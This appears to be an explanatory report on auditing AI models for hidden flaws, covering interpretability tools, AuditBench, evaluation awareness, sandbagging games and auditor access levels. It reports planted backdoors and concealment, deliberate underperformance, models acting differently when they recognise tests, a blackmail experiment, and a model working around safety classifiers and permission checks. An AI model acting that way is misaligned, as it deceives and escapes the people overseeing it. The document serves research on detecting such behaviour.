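As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that influence what the model writes. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. Their tools differ mainly in the kind of output the auditor reads.

| Tool | How it works | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Learns the pattern of activity that accompanies one known behaviour | A warning when the pattern appears |
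| Sparse autoencoder | Splits the activity into many separate features | A list of active features, such as one for government regulation |
| Logit lens and Jacobian lens | Convert activity from a middle layer into words | Concepts present before the model answers |
| Steering vector | Adds a chosen pattern to the activity, such as the difference between honest and dishonest answers | A changed answer to compare with the normal one |
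| Activation oracle | Uses a second model trained to answer questions about activity | A description in plain language |
| Natural language autoencoder | Translates activity into text, then back into activity | A description, and a measure of how much it left out |

Natural language autoencoders are the newest way to turn a model's activations into readable text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model they wanted to study to describe a set of activations in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Both copies receive a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original. A description that omits something important should make the reconstruction worse.

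This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so two copies of a model could in principle develop a private code that reconstructs the numbers well and misleads a human reader. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on in all three Claude models they tried. They also used the method in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. They confirmed such findings with other methods, including changes to the prompt. It is sensible to confirm findings from any tool of this kind in the same way.

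Anthropic has since automated part of the reading. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an investigator model with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model scores each internal state of interest from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the state to something the model did. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of the transcripts scored at least 6 for awareness of being tested.

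A reading can show that a pattern was present, but not that it caused the behaviour. To test that, researchers change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes too. When Anthropic suppressed the pattern for awareness of a grader in Mythos 5, the model communicated differently during coding exercises, which is evidence that the pattern affected its behaviour.

The readings also depend on which version of a tool the auditor uses. The Jacobian lens averages its calculations over many positions in a text, some of which add mostly noise. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. This version recovered the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. They describe the work as preliminary, but it suggests that an auditor using the older lens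 could have missed some of those steps.

### The auditing games of 2025

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model may have examined a sound model or missed a flaw. In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden flaw and other teams try to identify it. This removes the uncertainty because the organisers know what the flaw is.

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They gave a model a hidden objective based on reward hacking, then trained it to conceal the objective when questioned. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Marks and colleagues also introduced user sampling and used text completion, and later auditors adopted both methods. Both exploit the fact that a model trained to keep a secret as an assistant may still reveal it in another role.

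Another game that year, by Taylor and colleagues, involved models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Teams that could see only the models' inputs and outputs (black-box access) could not identify them. Deliberate underperformance is harder for an auditor to detect than a strange opinion or habit, because a model that hides a skill and a model that lacks it both give wrong answers.

Three successes out of four is encouraging, but it is one result about one flaw. Human games are also hard to repeat, because they need skilled people with time to spare, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. Bricken and colleagues therefore had AI agents, which can start afresh every time, investigate the model from Marks and colleagues' game instead of human teams. This made the experiment repeatable, but it still covered only one model.

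### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the idea to 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, are obvious, but others need a particular trigger. For example, some models subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and others give uncritical praise only to Anthropic researchers.

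Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one group of models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other group on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations that had found the behaviour in the model. Many of the resulting models readily admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further against admissions. The milder method used only examples of good concealment, while the stronger one also penalised examples in which the model revealed the behaviour. Combining the two planting methods with the two concealment methods for each of the 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

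The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for more than 11,000 runs in total.

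| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with automatically generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with automatically generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

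The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. For each, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

The agent's success depended as much on how the model had acquired its flaw as on the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models trained with documents and the milder concealment training, but only 22.2 per cent on models trained with conversations and the stronger concealment training. Text completion with generated prompts found more than 80 per cent of the behaviours planted through documents, probably because continuing a document resembles the way those models learned. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine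 of the 12 made the result worse.

The tools that read or alter a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on the two groups with the stronger concealment training.

Some individual cases were more impressive. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs using ordinary chat. A sparse autoencoder, which picked up features connected with regulation and criticism of government, raised this to eight runs, and an activation oracle raised it to 14. But prefilling with generated prompts succeeded in 15 runs without looking inside the model. This was also one of 12 models on which Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools, so the gains may be smaller on an unfamiliar model.

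### Why good tools do not always help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained useful clues before giving the tool to the agent. Several tools that looked good in this check did not help in a full investigation. The agent often left them unused. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs where it had that tool. When it had prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

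Other tools distracted the agent from more useful work. A model steered towards honesty often admitted to faults it did not have, which the agent then spent its time investigating. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model themselves only about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat. The summaries helped agents recognise some behaviours but made them worse at recognising others. The agent recognised a model that deferred to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs with Petri, compared with 17 without it, but recognised one that withheld information to protect animals in 37 runs with Petri, compared with 60 without it.

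The agent also had trouble interpreting clues. One planted behaviour was to write the expected answers into programs when a problem was impossible to solve. The sparse autoencoder correctly highlighted features about the inputs and outputs of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles. Another model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation continued. Petri's summaries described this accurately, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

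Developers of auditing tools should therefore report how often people or agents reach the right conclusion with a tool, as well as whether its output contains the answer. Some of the gap may close as agents improve, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available in 2026. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provided some evidence of this in May, when they reported that agents with natural language autoencoders beat the comparison methods on a benchmark that required a full investigation of a deliberately misaligned model. The agents sometimes succeeded without seeing the model's training data, which would suit an outside auditor who has the model but not that data.

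### What a clean audit is worth

Detection rates allow a rough calculation of how much an audit that finds nothing should reassure anyone. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a serious hidden flaw, and let d be the chance that the audit would find it. If the audit never accuses a sound model, then:

Chance of a flaw after a clean audit = p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

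Suppose the chance of a flaw before the audit, p, is 10 per cent. With the best average detection rate in AuditBench, 58 per cent, a clean audit lowers that chance to 4.5 per cent. With the 22.2 per cent rate for the hardest group of models, a clean audit lowers it only to 8 per cent, which would barely change a decision about release.

Even these figures overstate how well the agent would do in a real audit. AuditBench counts a run as successful if one of ten guesses is right, but a real auditor would still have to work out which one. Every model in the benchmark has a planted flaw, so the results do not show how often the agent would report a flaw in a model that has none. Repeating the audit helps less than it appears to, because later runs often miss a flaw for the same reason the first one did.

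### Planted flaws and natural ones

A more basic objection, which Sheshadri and colleagues raise themselves, is that planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise by accident. Their models were trained briefly towards a single behaviour, and Minder and colleagues found that such training changes a small part of the model's activity in ways that are easy to read. An aim that emerged gradually over months of reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks might leave no such trace. It might also not fit into the one-sentence description that auditors in these games have to produce.

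One reply is to make the planted flaws harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues planted flaws by two methods and trained the models not to admit to them, and detection rates fell sharply. In one respect, their models may be harder to audit than natural cases, because nobody has deliberately trained a commercial model to hide a particular flaw from auditors. Mythos 5's claim about its code came to light in ordinary use. But adding concealment does not answer the point about narrow training, since all 56 models still received narrow training.

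Another reply is that auditors have used the same tools to find flaws that no one planted. The audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 both found that the models recognised tests without saying so. Anthropic's readings also indicated that Mythos 5 represented some of its reckless actions as transgressions while carrying them out. These findings show that the tools can work on real models, but they don't show how many flaws the auditors missed, because auditors can check their results against a known answer only when a flaw was planted.

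Auditing games are useful to some extent for comparing tools, even if their absolute detection rates do not carry over to natural flaws. In AuditBench, however, the comparison depended on the training method, and tools that helped on one group of models hurt on another. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that researchers should test tools on many kinds of model, since nobody knows which kind future systems will resemble. For now, the detection rates are best treated as an optimistic estimate of how well a small automated auditor would perform.

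A developer could get a more relevant figure by planting several flaws in copies of the model it intends to release. It would give its auditors these copies mixed with unaltered ones, all unlabelled, and publish how many flaws they found and how many unaltered copies they flagged. The flaws would still be artificial, but the test would use the actual model, tools and team, and the results would include false alarms.

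### An alignment assessment in practice

Leading developers' system cards now include alignment assessments that combine several of these methods. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, from 1 September 2026, is a detailed example. The company reviewed reports from pilot use, monitored the model's work inside Anthropic, searched the training records, ran an automated behavioural audit, tested the model's honesty and examined its internal activity. It also tested whether the model could complete hidden tasks without detection, control what it wrote in its reasoning, or misbehave so rarely that a tester would probably miss it. The card also includes Claude's own review of the assessment, which is useful for catching errors but is hardly independent.

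In the behavioural audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify. It was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Under pressure, it was less honest than other recent Claude models and, when little harm seemed likely, more often followed instructions to assert things it knew enough to recognise as false.

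Monitoring of internal use found behaviour that matters more for safety. In rare cases, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests) or malfunctioning permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. Very rarely, it launched other agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses it monitored, and judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursuing an aim of its own. A rate just below that limit would still mean almost 1,000 cases in 10 million responses. An outside tester also saw the model use a security flaw to read files beyond its test environment, an incident Anthropic rated as low-severity.

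The monitoring found no deliberate underperformance, openly malicious acts or long-running deception. However, Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling its written reasoning and at carrying out side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which is a reason to trust the monitoring results less.

Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low, but raised this to low after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. It kept that rating for Claude Opus 5.5 later in September. Mowshowitz, who disputed the company's decision on automated research in November, tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was still low for Mythos 5.2.

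Anthropic's *Risk Report* from August sets out the argument behind the rating. The company considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the particular training these models received, and the alignment assessment. It rates each reason as making such a flaw only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion depends on combining them, which works only if they do not share a weakness, and at least two of them may. Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models rests partly on earlier assessments, so a flaw that such assessments cannot detect would undermine both reasons.

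The company makes a weaker claim about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It does not rule out unknown flaws of this kind, but argues that their expected harm is low. It acknowledges that such flaws may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects, that models may have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. AuditBench gives some reason to think that context-dependent flaws can be hard to find. Using ordinary chat, the agent rarely identified the model that praised only Anthropic researchers, and none of the tools that read internal activity helped. User sampling with generated prompts did help, because the model produced imaginary users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

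### How far to rely on interpretability

*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argues against relying on interpretability to determine whether a model is deceptive. Many researchers once hoped it could do this, since a deceptive model might control what it writes more easily than what happens inside it. But the tools make errors, researchers have no independent record of a model's real aims to check the results against, and failing to find signs of deception does not prove that there is none. Nanda thinks methods based on a model's outputs also have a basic limit, because a sufficiently intelligent system could get around them. He therefore recommends using both, as parts of a larger set of safeguards.

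By the end of that year, Nanda's own team at Google DeepMind had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on practical safety problems where it could measure progress, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work, but now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to catch misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words, and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic uses in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

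The evidence from AuditBench and from audits of real models suggests that an auditor can use an internal reading as a lead and then confirm it by changing the prompt or the model's internal activity, but should give little weight to a reading that shows nothing wrong. However, the alternatives to internal readings are getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Auditors may have to depend more on internal readings before anyone has shown that they are reliable.

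## Checking whether a model behaves differently when tested

Forecasters and auditors both assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Forecasters extend trends in test scores, which predict real ability only if the models performed as well as they could. Auditors test a model in invented situations and draw conclusions about how it behaves in real ones. Both methods can fail if a model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and then acts differently, or if it deliberately scores below its ability (sandbagging).

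Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same anyway, a property cheema calls evaluation invariance. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave better because it suspects a test, or worse because it thinks that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

### Three ways to measure evaluation awareness

The simplest check is to ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. Li and colleagues collected 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use, showed them to 12 models, and asked each model up to five questions about where each transcript came from. A transcript's score was the fraction of answers that pointed to a test, so four out of five gave 0.8. They then calculated each model's AUROC, the probability that a random test transcript would score higher than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect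 recognition gives 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among each company's models, the newest scored highest.

These scores depend partly on the wording of the questions. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 what had motivated certain programming and office tasks, it almost never answered that someone was measuring its performance, but it usually said yes when asked whether the same tasks came from a benchmark. The scores also depend on which real conversations are used, because all the models judged those written by Claude the most realistic. Replacing up to nine of the last messages did not remove this effect. An auditor who replays one company's conversations through another company's model should therefore check how test-like those conversations seem.

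Li and colleagues treat a model's answer to a direct question about whether it is being tested as an upper bound on its ability to recognise tests, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

Another way is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) counts even tentative remarks, such as "this might be a test", so a stricter grader would report a lower rate. In Apollo Research's tests for scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate on one set of artificial tests rose from 20 to 80 per cent during post-training. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* explains that these tests closely resembled some of Anthropic's training exercises, which is a good reason to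 keep tests separate from training exercises.

Chinese models show the same trend. In June 2026, Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when they were being evaluated, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

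Counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested gives only a lower bound on how often the model recognises a test, because it can recognise one without mentioning it. The number of mentions can also rise for reasons unrelated to recognition. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30 per cent more of these remarks than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic attributed mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the results.

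Auditors with white-box access can check a model's activations for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. According to the notes on Mythos Preview, the model suspected it was being tested, but didn't say so, in about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests.

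Anthropic's later measure counts only awareness linked to something the model did. On this measure, cheema gives rates of 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 35 for Mythos 5.1, 36 for Opus 5.5 and 43 for Mythos 5.2. Other transcripts may involve awareness that had no visible effect. Yet in an audit of roughly 4,100 investigations, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 mentioned tests about as often as earlier models did, so counting mentions alone would have missed the rise in the internal readings.

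### Whether awareness changes behaviour

An auditor can't work out how far to correct a result from the awareness rate alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the conversations it takes to be real and in 1 per cent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 43 per cent of an audit's conversations, the audit will find misbehaviour in 0.43 × 1 + 0.57 × 10, or about 6 per cent, of them. If it recognises 90 per cent, the audit will find misbehaviour in only about 2 per cent, although the rate in real use is still 10 per cent. cheema's main criticism of the Mythos 5.2 system card is that it gives little or no information about the direction or size of awareness's effect on behaviour, so readers cannot make this correction.

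One way to check is to compare how a model behaves when it says it is being tested with how it behaves when it says it is not. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 an opportunity to blackmail someone and asked it whether the situation was an evaluation. The model chose blackmail in 6 per cent of the cases where it said it was being evaluated and in 54 per cent of the cases where it said it was not. But the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so this comparison can't prove that suspecting a test made the model less likely to choose blackmail.

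A better test is to suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. When they adjusted its activations, it behaved in tests as it did with real users. This shows that the method can work, though only on a difference that the researchers had trained into the model.

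Some evidence also comes from models without a planted difference. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that suppressing internal features connected with fake or suspicious content reduced a model's remarks about tests and increased its misaligned behaviour. The speaker thought the result fitted the idea that the model had misbehaved less because it was aware of being tested, but noted that questions about causation remained. One is whether suppressing these features also made the model worse at noticing suspicious requests. A useful control would be to suppress unrelated features by the same amount.

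Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) reached a different result by editing the written reasoning of open-weight models. Adding or removing sentences about being in a test had little effect on what the models did next. In *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, Jonnalagadda (2026) changed the prompts instead. Across about 32,000 responses from six models, the framing of the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than the models' remarks about tests did.

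The findings are compatible if a model's written remarks about tests are mostly a by-product of awareness, while the prompt and the model's internal state influence its behaviour. Nayan and colleagues add that spotting a test, acting on what it notices and controlling it are distinct skills, so a model can be good at the first without having the others. An auditor should therefore not infer a large effect on behaviour from frequent remarks about tests, or no effect from their absence.

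Models can also behave worse when they think they are being tested. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* lists several works on this, including *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*, by Rajamanoharan and Nanda. Anthropic now measures whether a model carries out seriously harmful actions after deciding that its surroundings are not real. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were much less likely to do so than Mythos 5. This measure is valuable because a model may mistake a real setting for a simulation and cause real harm.

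Making tests more realistic avoids the need to alter the model. The best evidence that this helps is OpenAI's Replay method, which predicted changes in misbehaviour after release much better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts did. Some of that advantage may come from choosing more typical conversations, not from making the model less aware of being tested. Realism is also becoming harder to achieve. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that small models mostly rely on the format of a prompt, while those with around 12 billion weights reason more about the situation. Removing exam-style formatting may be enough for small models, but a capable agent needs a believable task. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) warns that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal that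 a task is a test.

### The auditing game on sandbagging

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a game with FAR.AI and Anthropic to test ways of detecting sandbagging (Taylor, Black et al., *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). A red team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed unless the input contained a password, Cedar on many tests and Oak only on hacking exercises. The password let the organisers confirm that the hidden ability was there. The other three models did not sandbag, though two had odd but harmless habits.

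A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It could compare them with a weaker model it knew to be sound. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, change prompts and examine activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

The blue team correctly classified one of five models in the first phase and two in the second. At first it suspected all three sound models and named Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only one fit to deploy. Training then led the team to identify Cedar as a sandbagger and clear one sound model. But it ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises and dropped its earlier, correct suspicion of that model. In an easier trial game, the team had caught one of two sandbaggers, become moderately suspicious of the other, and accused no sound models.

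| Method | Sandbagging models | Sound models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed Cedar; gave some clues about Oak | Many false alarms |
| Changing the prompt | Raised Oak's hacking score by 8 points; did little for Cedar | Often improved as much, even with irrelevant prompts |
| Probes for deception | Gave correct warnings about Cedar; failed on Oak | Harmless habits set off false alarms |
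| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Restored full performance in both (for Oak, only in analysis after the game) | Sometimes improved by 10 points or more |
| Training on a different test | Worked on Cedar, but is weak against narrow sandbagging | The trusted model also improved |
| Training the model not to refuse | No improvement | Not useful for telling the models apart |

The transcripts misled the team because the sandbagging models' mistakes looked like those of a weaker model, and the team's own expectations misled it too. An AI agent that read the transcripts became suspicious of a model that was not sandbagging because its score, 49.9 per cent, was so close to 50. The team was 95 per cent confident that another model was sandbagging, but it was a copy of the trusted weak model, altered to look larger. The game's rules rewarded high confidence, so the team may have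 overstated its confidence.

The team should have trusted the probes more. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, but the team was not sure what the probes were detecting and largely ignored them. After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried two other methods. Sparse autoencoders picked out some suspicious features, and adding noise to the activations gave ambiguous results. By then they knew which models were sandbagging, so these results are weak evidence that either method would have won the game.

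Ten models across both games and one blue team are too few to establish a general detection rate. The red team also trained the sandbagging in directly, which is closer to what a malicious developer would do than to sandbagging that emerges by accident. A model that started sandbagging without being trained to might reveal its plan in its written reasoning, or might resist detection more actively. Since GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when told to, a finding of no sandbagging, such as Anthropic's for Mythos 5.1, should be treated as weak evidence unless the developer shows that its monitors catch known cases.

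### Further training as a check on hidden ability

The most successful method in the game took four steps:

1. The team chose a problem that the model had trouble with.
2. It obtained a correct solution from a stronger model.
3. It trained the suspected model repeatedly on that one solution.
4. It ran the whole test again and measured the improvement.

The idea is that one example teaches a sound model little but can be enough to release an ability a model already has. The difference is not always clear. One sound model gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, and the trusted model gained 10 on part of a reasoning test. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking exercises, although the password raised its score by only 13. So an improvement does not prove sandbagging, and its size does not measure how much ability the model was hiding.

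Suppose the hacking model that solved 71 of 100 exercises solves 90 after training on one worked attack. When deciding on safeguards, the developer should compare 90 with its threshold, whether the model had been sandbagging or learned something from the training, because anyone who steals the weights could train it the same way. Taylor and colleagues likewise recommend this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging rather than to detect it.

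The method depends on having a correct solution to a problem of the same kind. A developer testing the strongest model has no stronger model to supply one, so it has to pay experts to write it, and for some dangerous tasks no safe example may exist. Because a model can sandbag on only one skill, the developer needs an example for each skill it tests. The example also must not reveal how to solve the rest of the test. After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues tried this training on noughts and crosses, and most models reached nearly 100 per cent because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves.

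The largest uncertainty is whether training would reveal an ability that a model hid for reasons of its own. Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained to hide an ability until given a password may be easier to unlock than such a model. If training does not improve a score, that is some evidence that the ability is absent, but an auditor should say which examples the testers used and whether the same procedure had worked on a model with a known hidden ability.

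### What an auditor can still conclude

High test awareness weakens some results more than others. If a model writes a working attack, it has the skill, whether or not it recognised the test. A low score is less certain because the model could have held back, so evaluators need to check whether further training raises it. Harmful behaviour in a recognised test still deserves a warning, because the model might do the same in a real situation that it mistook for a test.

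Good behaviour loses most of its value as evidence when a model is aware it is being tested. Apollo Research could not meaningfully assess Opus 4.6 because the model's awareness was so high, according to Longterm Wiki's *Evaluation Awareness*. Declining to give a verdict was better than reporting a pass that meant little. An auditor who can't reach a verdict can still publish the failures it saw, how often the model showed awareness of being tested, and any change in behaviour when the auditor suppressed that awareness. Anthropic has repeated automated audits, deception tests and a biology test with awareness suppressed, and outside auditors with enough access could do the same.

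Evidence from real work also helps, because there is no test for the model to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, in addition to running fixed tests and auditing agents. A model may still behave better if it knows it is being monitored, and internal use covers only some of the situations that the public will create.

Researchers disagree about whether to make tests harder to recognise or to train models to behave the same way when they recognise one. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude favour consistency. Under them, Claude may mention that it suspects a test but should act as if the consequences may be real. Consistency is the more durable aim because disguising tests will probably get harder as models improve. But to check for it, an auditor has to compare the model's behaviour in tests it recognises with its behaviour when it believes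 the situation is real. That comparison still requires realistic tests, evidence from actual use or a reliable way to suppress the model's awareness of being tested.

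## Giving auditors access and stating how sure they can be

An auditor needs access to a model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested, and needs the developer's permission to train it further to look for hidden abilities. An audit's ability to establish anything therefore depends heavily on what the developer lets the auditor see and do. If the audit report doesn't describe this access, readers cannot tell how thorough the search was.

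### What each kind of access lets an auditor check

Suppose the developer of the hacking model claims that the model would barely help a real attacker, that its safeguards block attacks, and that staff followed the company's release procedure. The auditor needs a different kind of access to check each claim.

| What the auditor gets | Claims the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| The final model with its safeguards | How the product behaves, and whether its safeguards stop known attacks |
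| A version without refusals | What the model could do if the safeguards failed |
| Permission to train a copy | What a thief could add, and whether the model hides ability |
| Weights and internal activity | Whether the model recognises tests without saying so |
| Training data and logs | Whether test questions leaked, and whether training rewarded cheating |
| Records of computer use | Whether the company trained models it did not disclose |
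| Decision records, incident reports and staff interviews | Whether staff followed the company's own procedures |
| Enough time | Whether a failure would survive better tools and repeated attempts |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four types of access. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities it gives to tokens. White-box access covers the weights and all internal activity. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, code, documents and logs, along with versions of the model that don't refuse requests and permission to fine-tune. People use these labels loosely, so an audit report should list what the auditor could access.

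Documents are of little use to an auditor who does not know which ones matter. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks that giving an auditor a million documents is as little use as giving none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

The type of account an auditor uses can also affect the results. In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. An auditor with a staff account should therefore repeat some tests as an ordinary customer.

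### The case against black-box audits

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the main argument for giving auditors more than query access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor who can only send queries learns only how the model responds to the inputs they tried. An auditor with the weights can also calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer, study the model's internal activity, and fine-tune it. Training records and internal test results help auditors aim tests at likely weaknesses. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to disclose what access they had, because a clean result is weaker evidence when the auditor had less access.

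Later experiments partly support this argument. In the 2025 auditing game on sandbagging, black-box access was not enough, and the most successful method required training the models. But the best tools in AuditBench required only control over the input format. For now, an auditor who has to bargain for access should probably ask first for permission to train the model and full control over its inputs, and then for access to its internal activity.

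### Four assurance levels

An assurance level is a grade for how much the auditors verified for themselves, and so how far readers can rely on their conclusion. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, and some internal information | Most of what the company says | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks |
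| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of internals, samples of logs, safety arguments, and interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and staff followed the release procedure |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
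| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks | The company has kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat |

At AAL-1, the auditor can find glaring problems in one system but learns little about the rest of the company. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and confirms that the model under test is the one customers use. An AAL-3 audit covers the whole company. AAL-4 is based partly on arms control, where each side assumes that the other may cheat.

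The rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers within a year of the frontier, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that conduct or promote such assessments, so they have an interest in more auditing. But they admit that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some other professions' standards.

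They judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. The first obstacle is that an auditor can verify every document and model the company provides and still miss something the company left out. An employee can switch off a safety feature in moments or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

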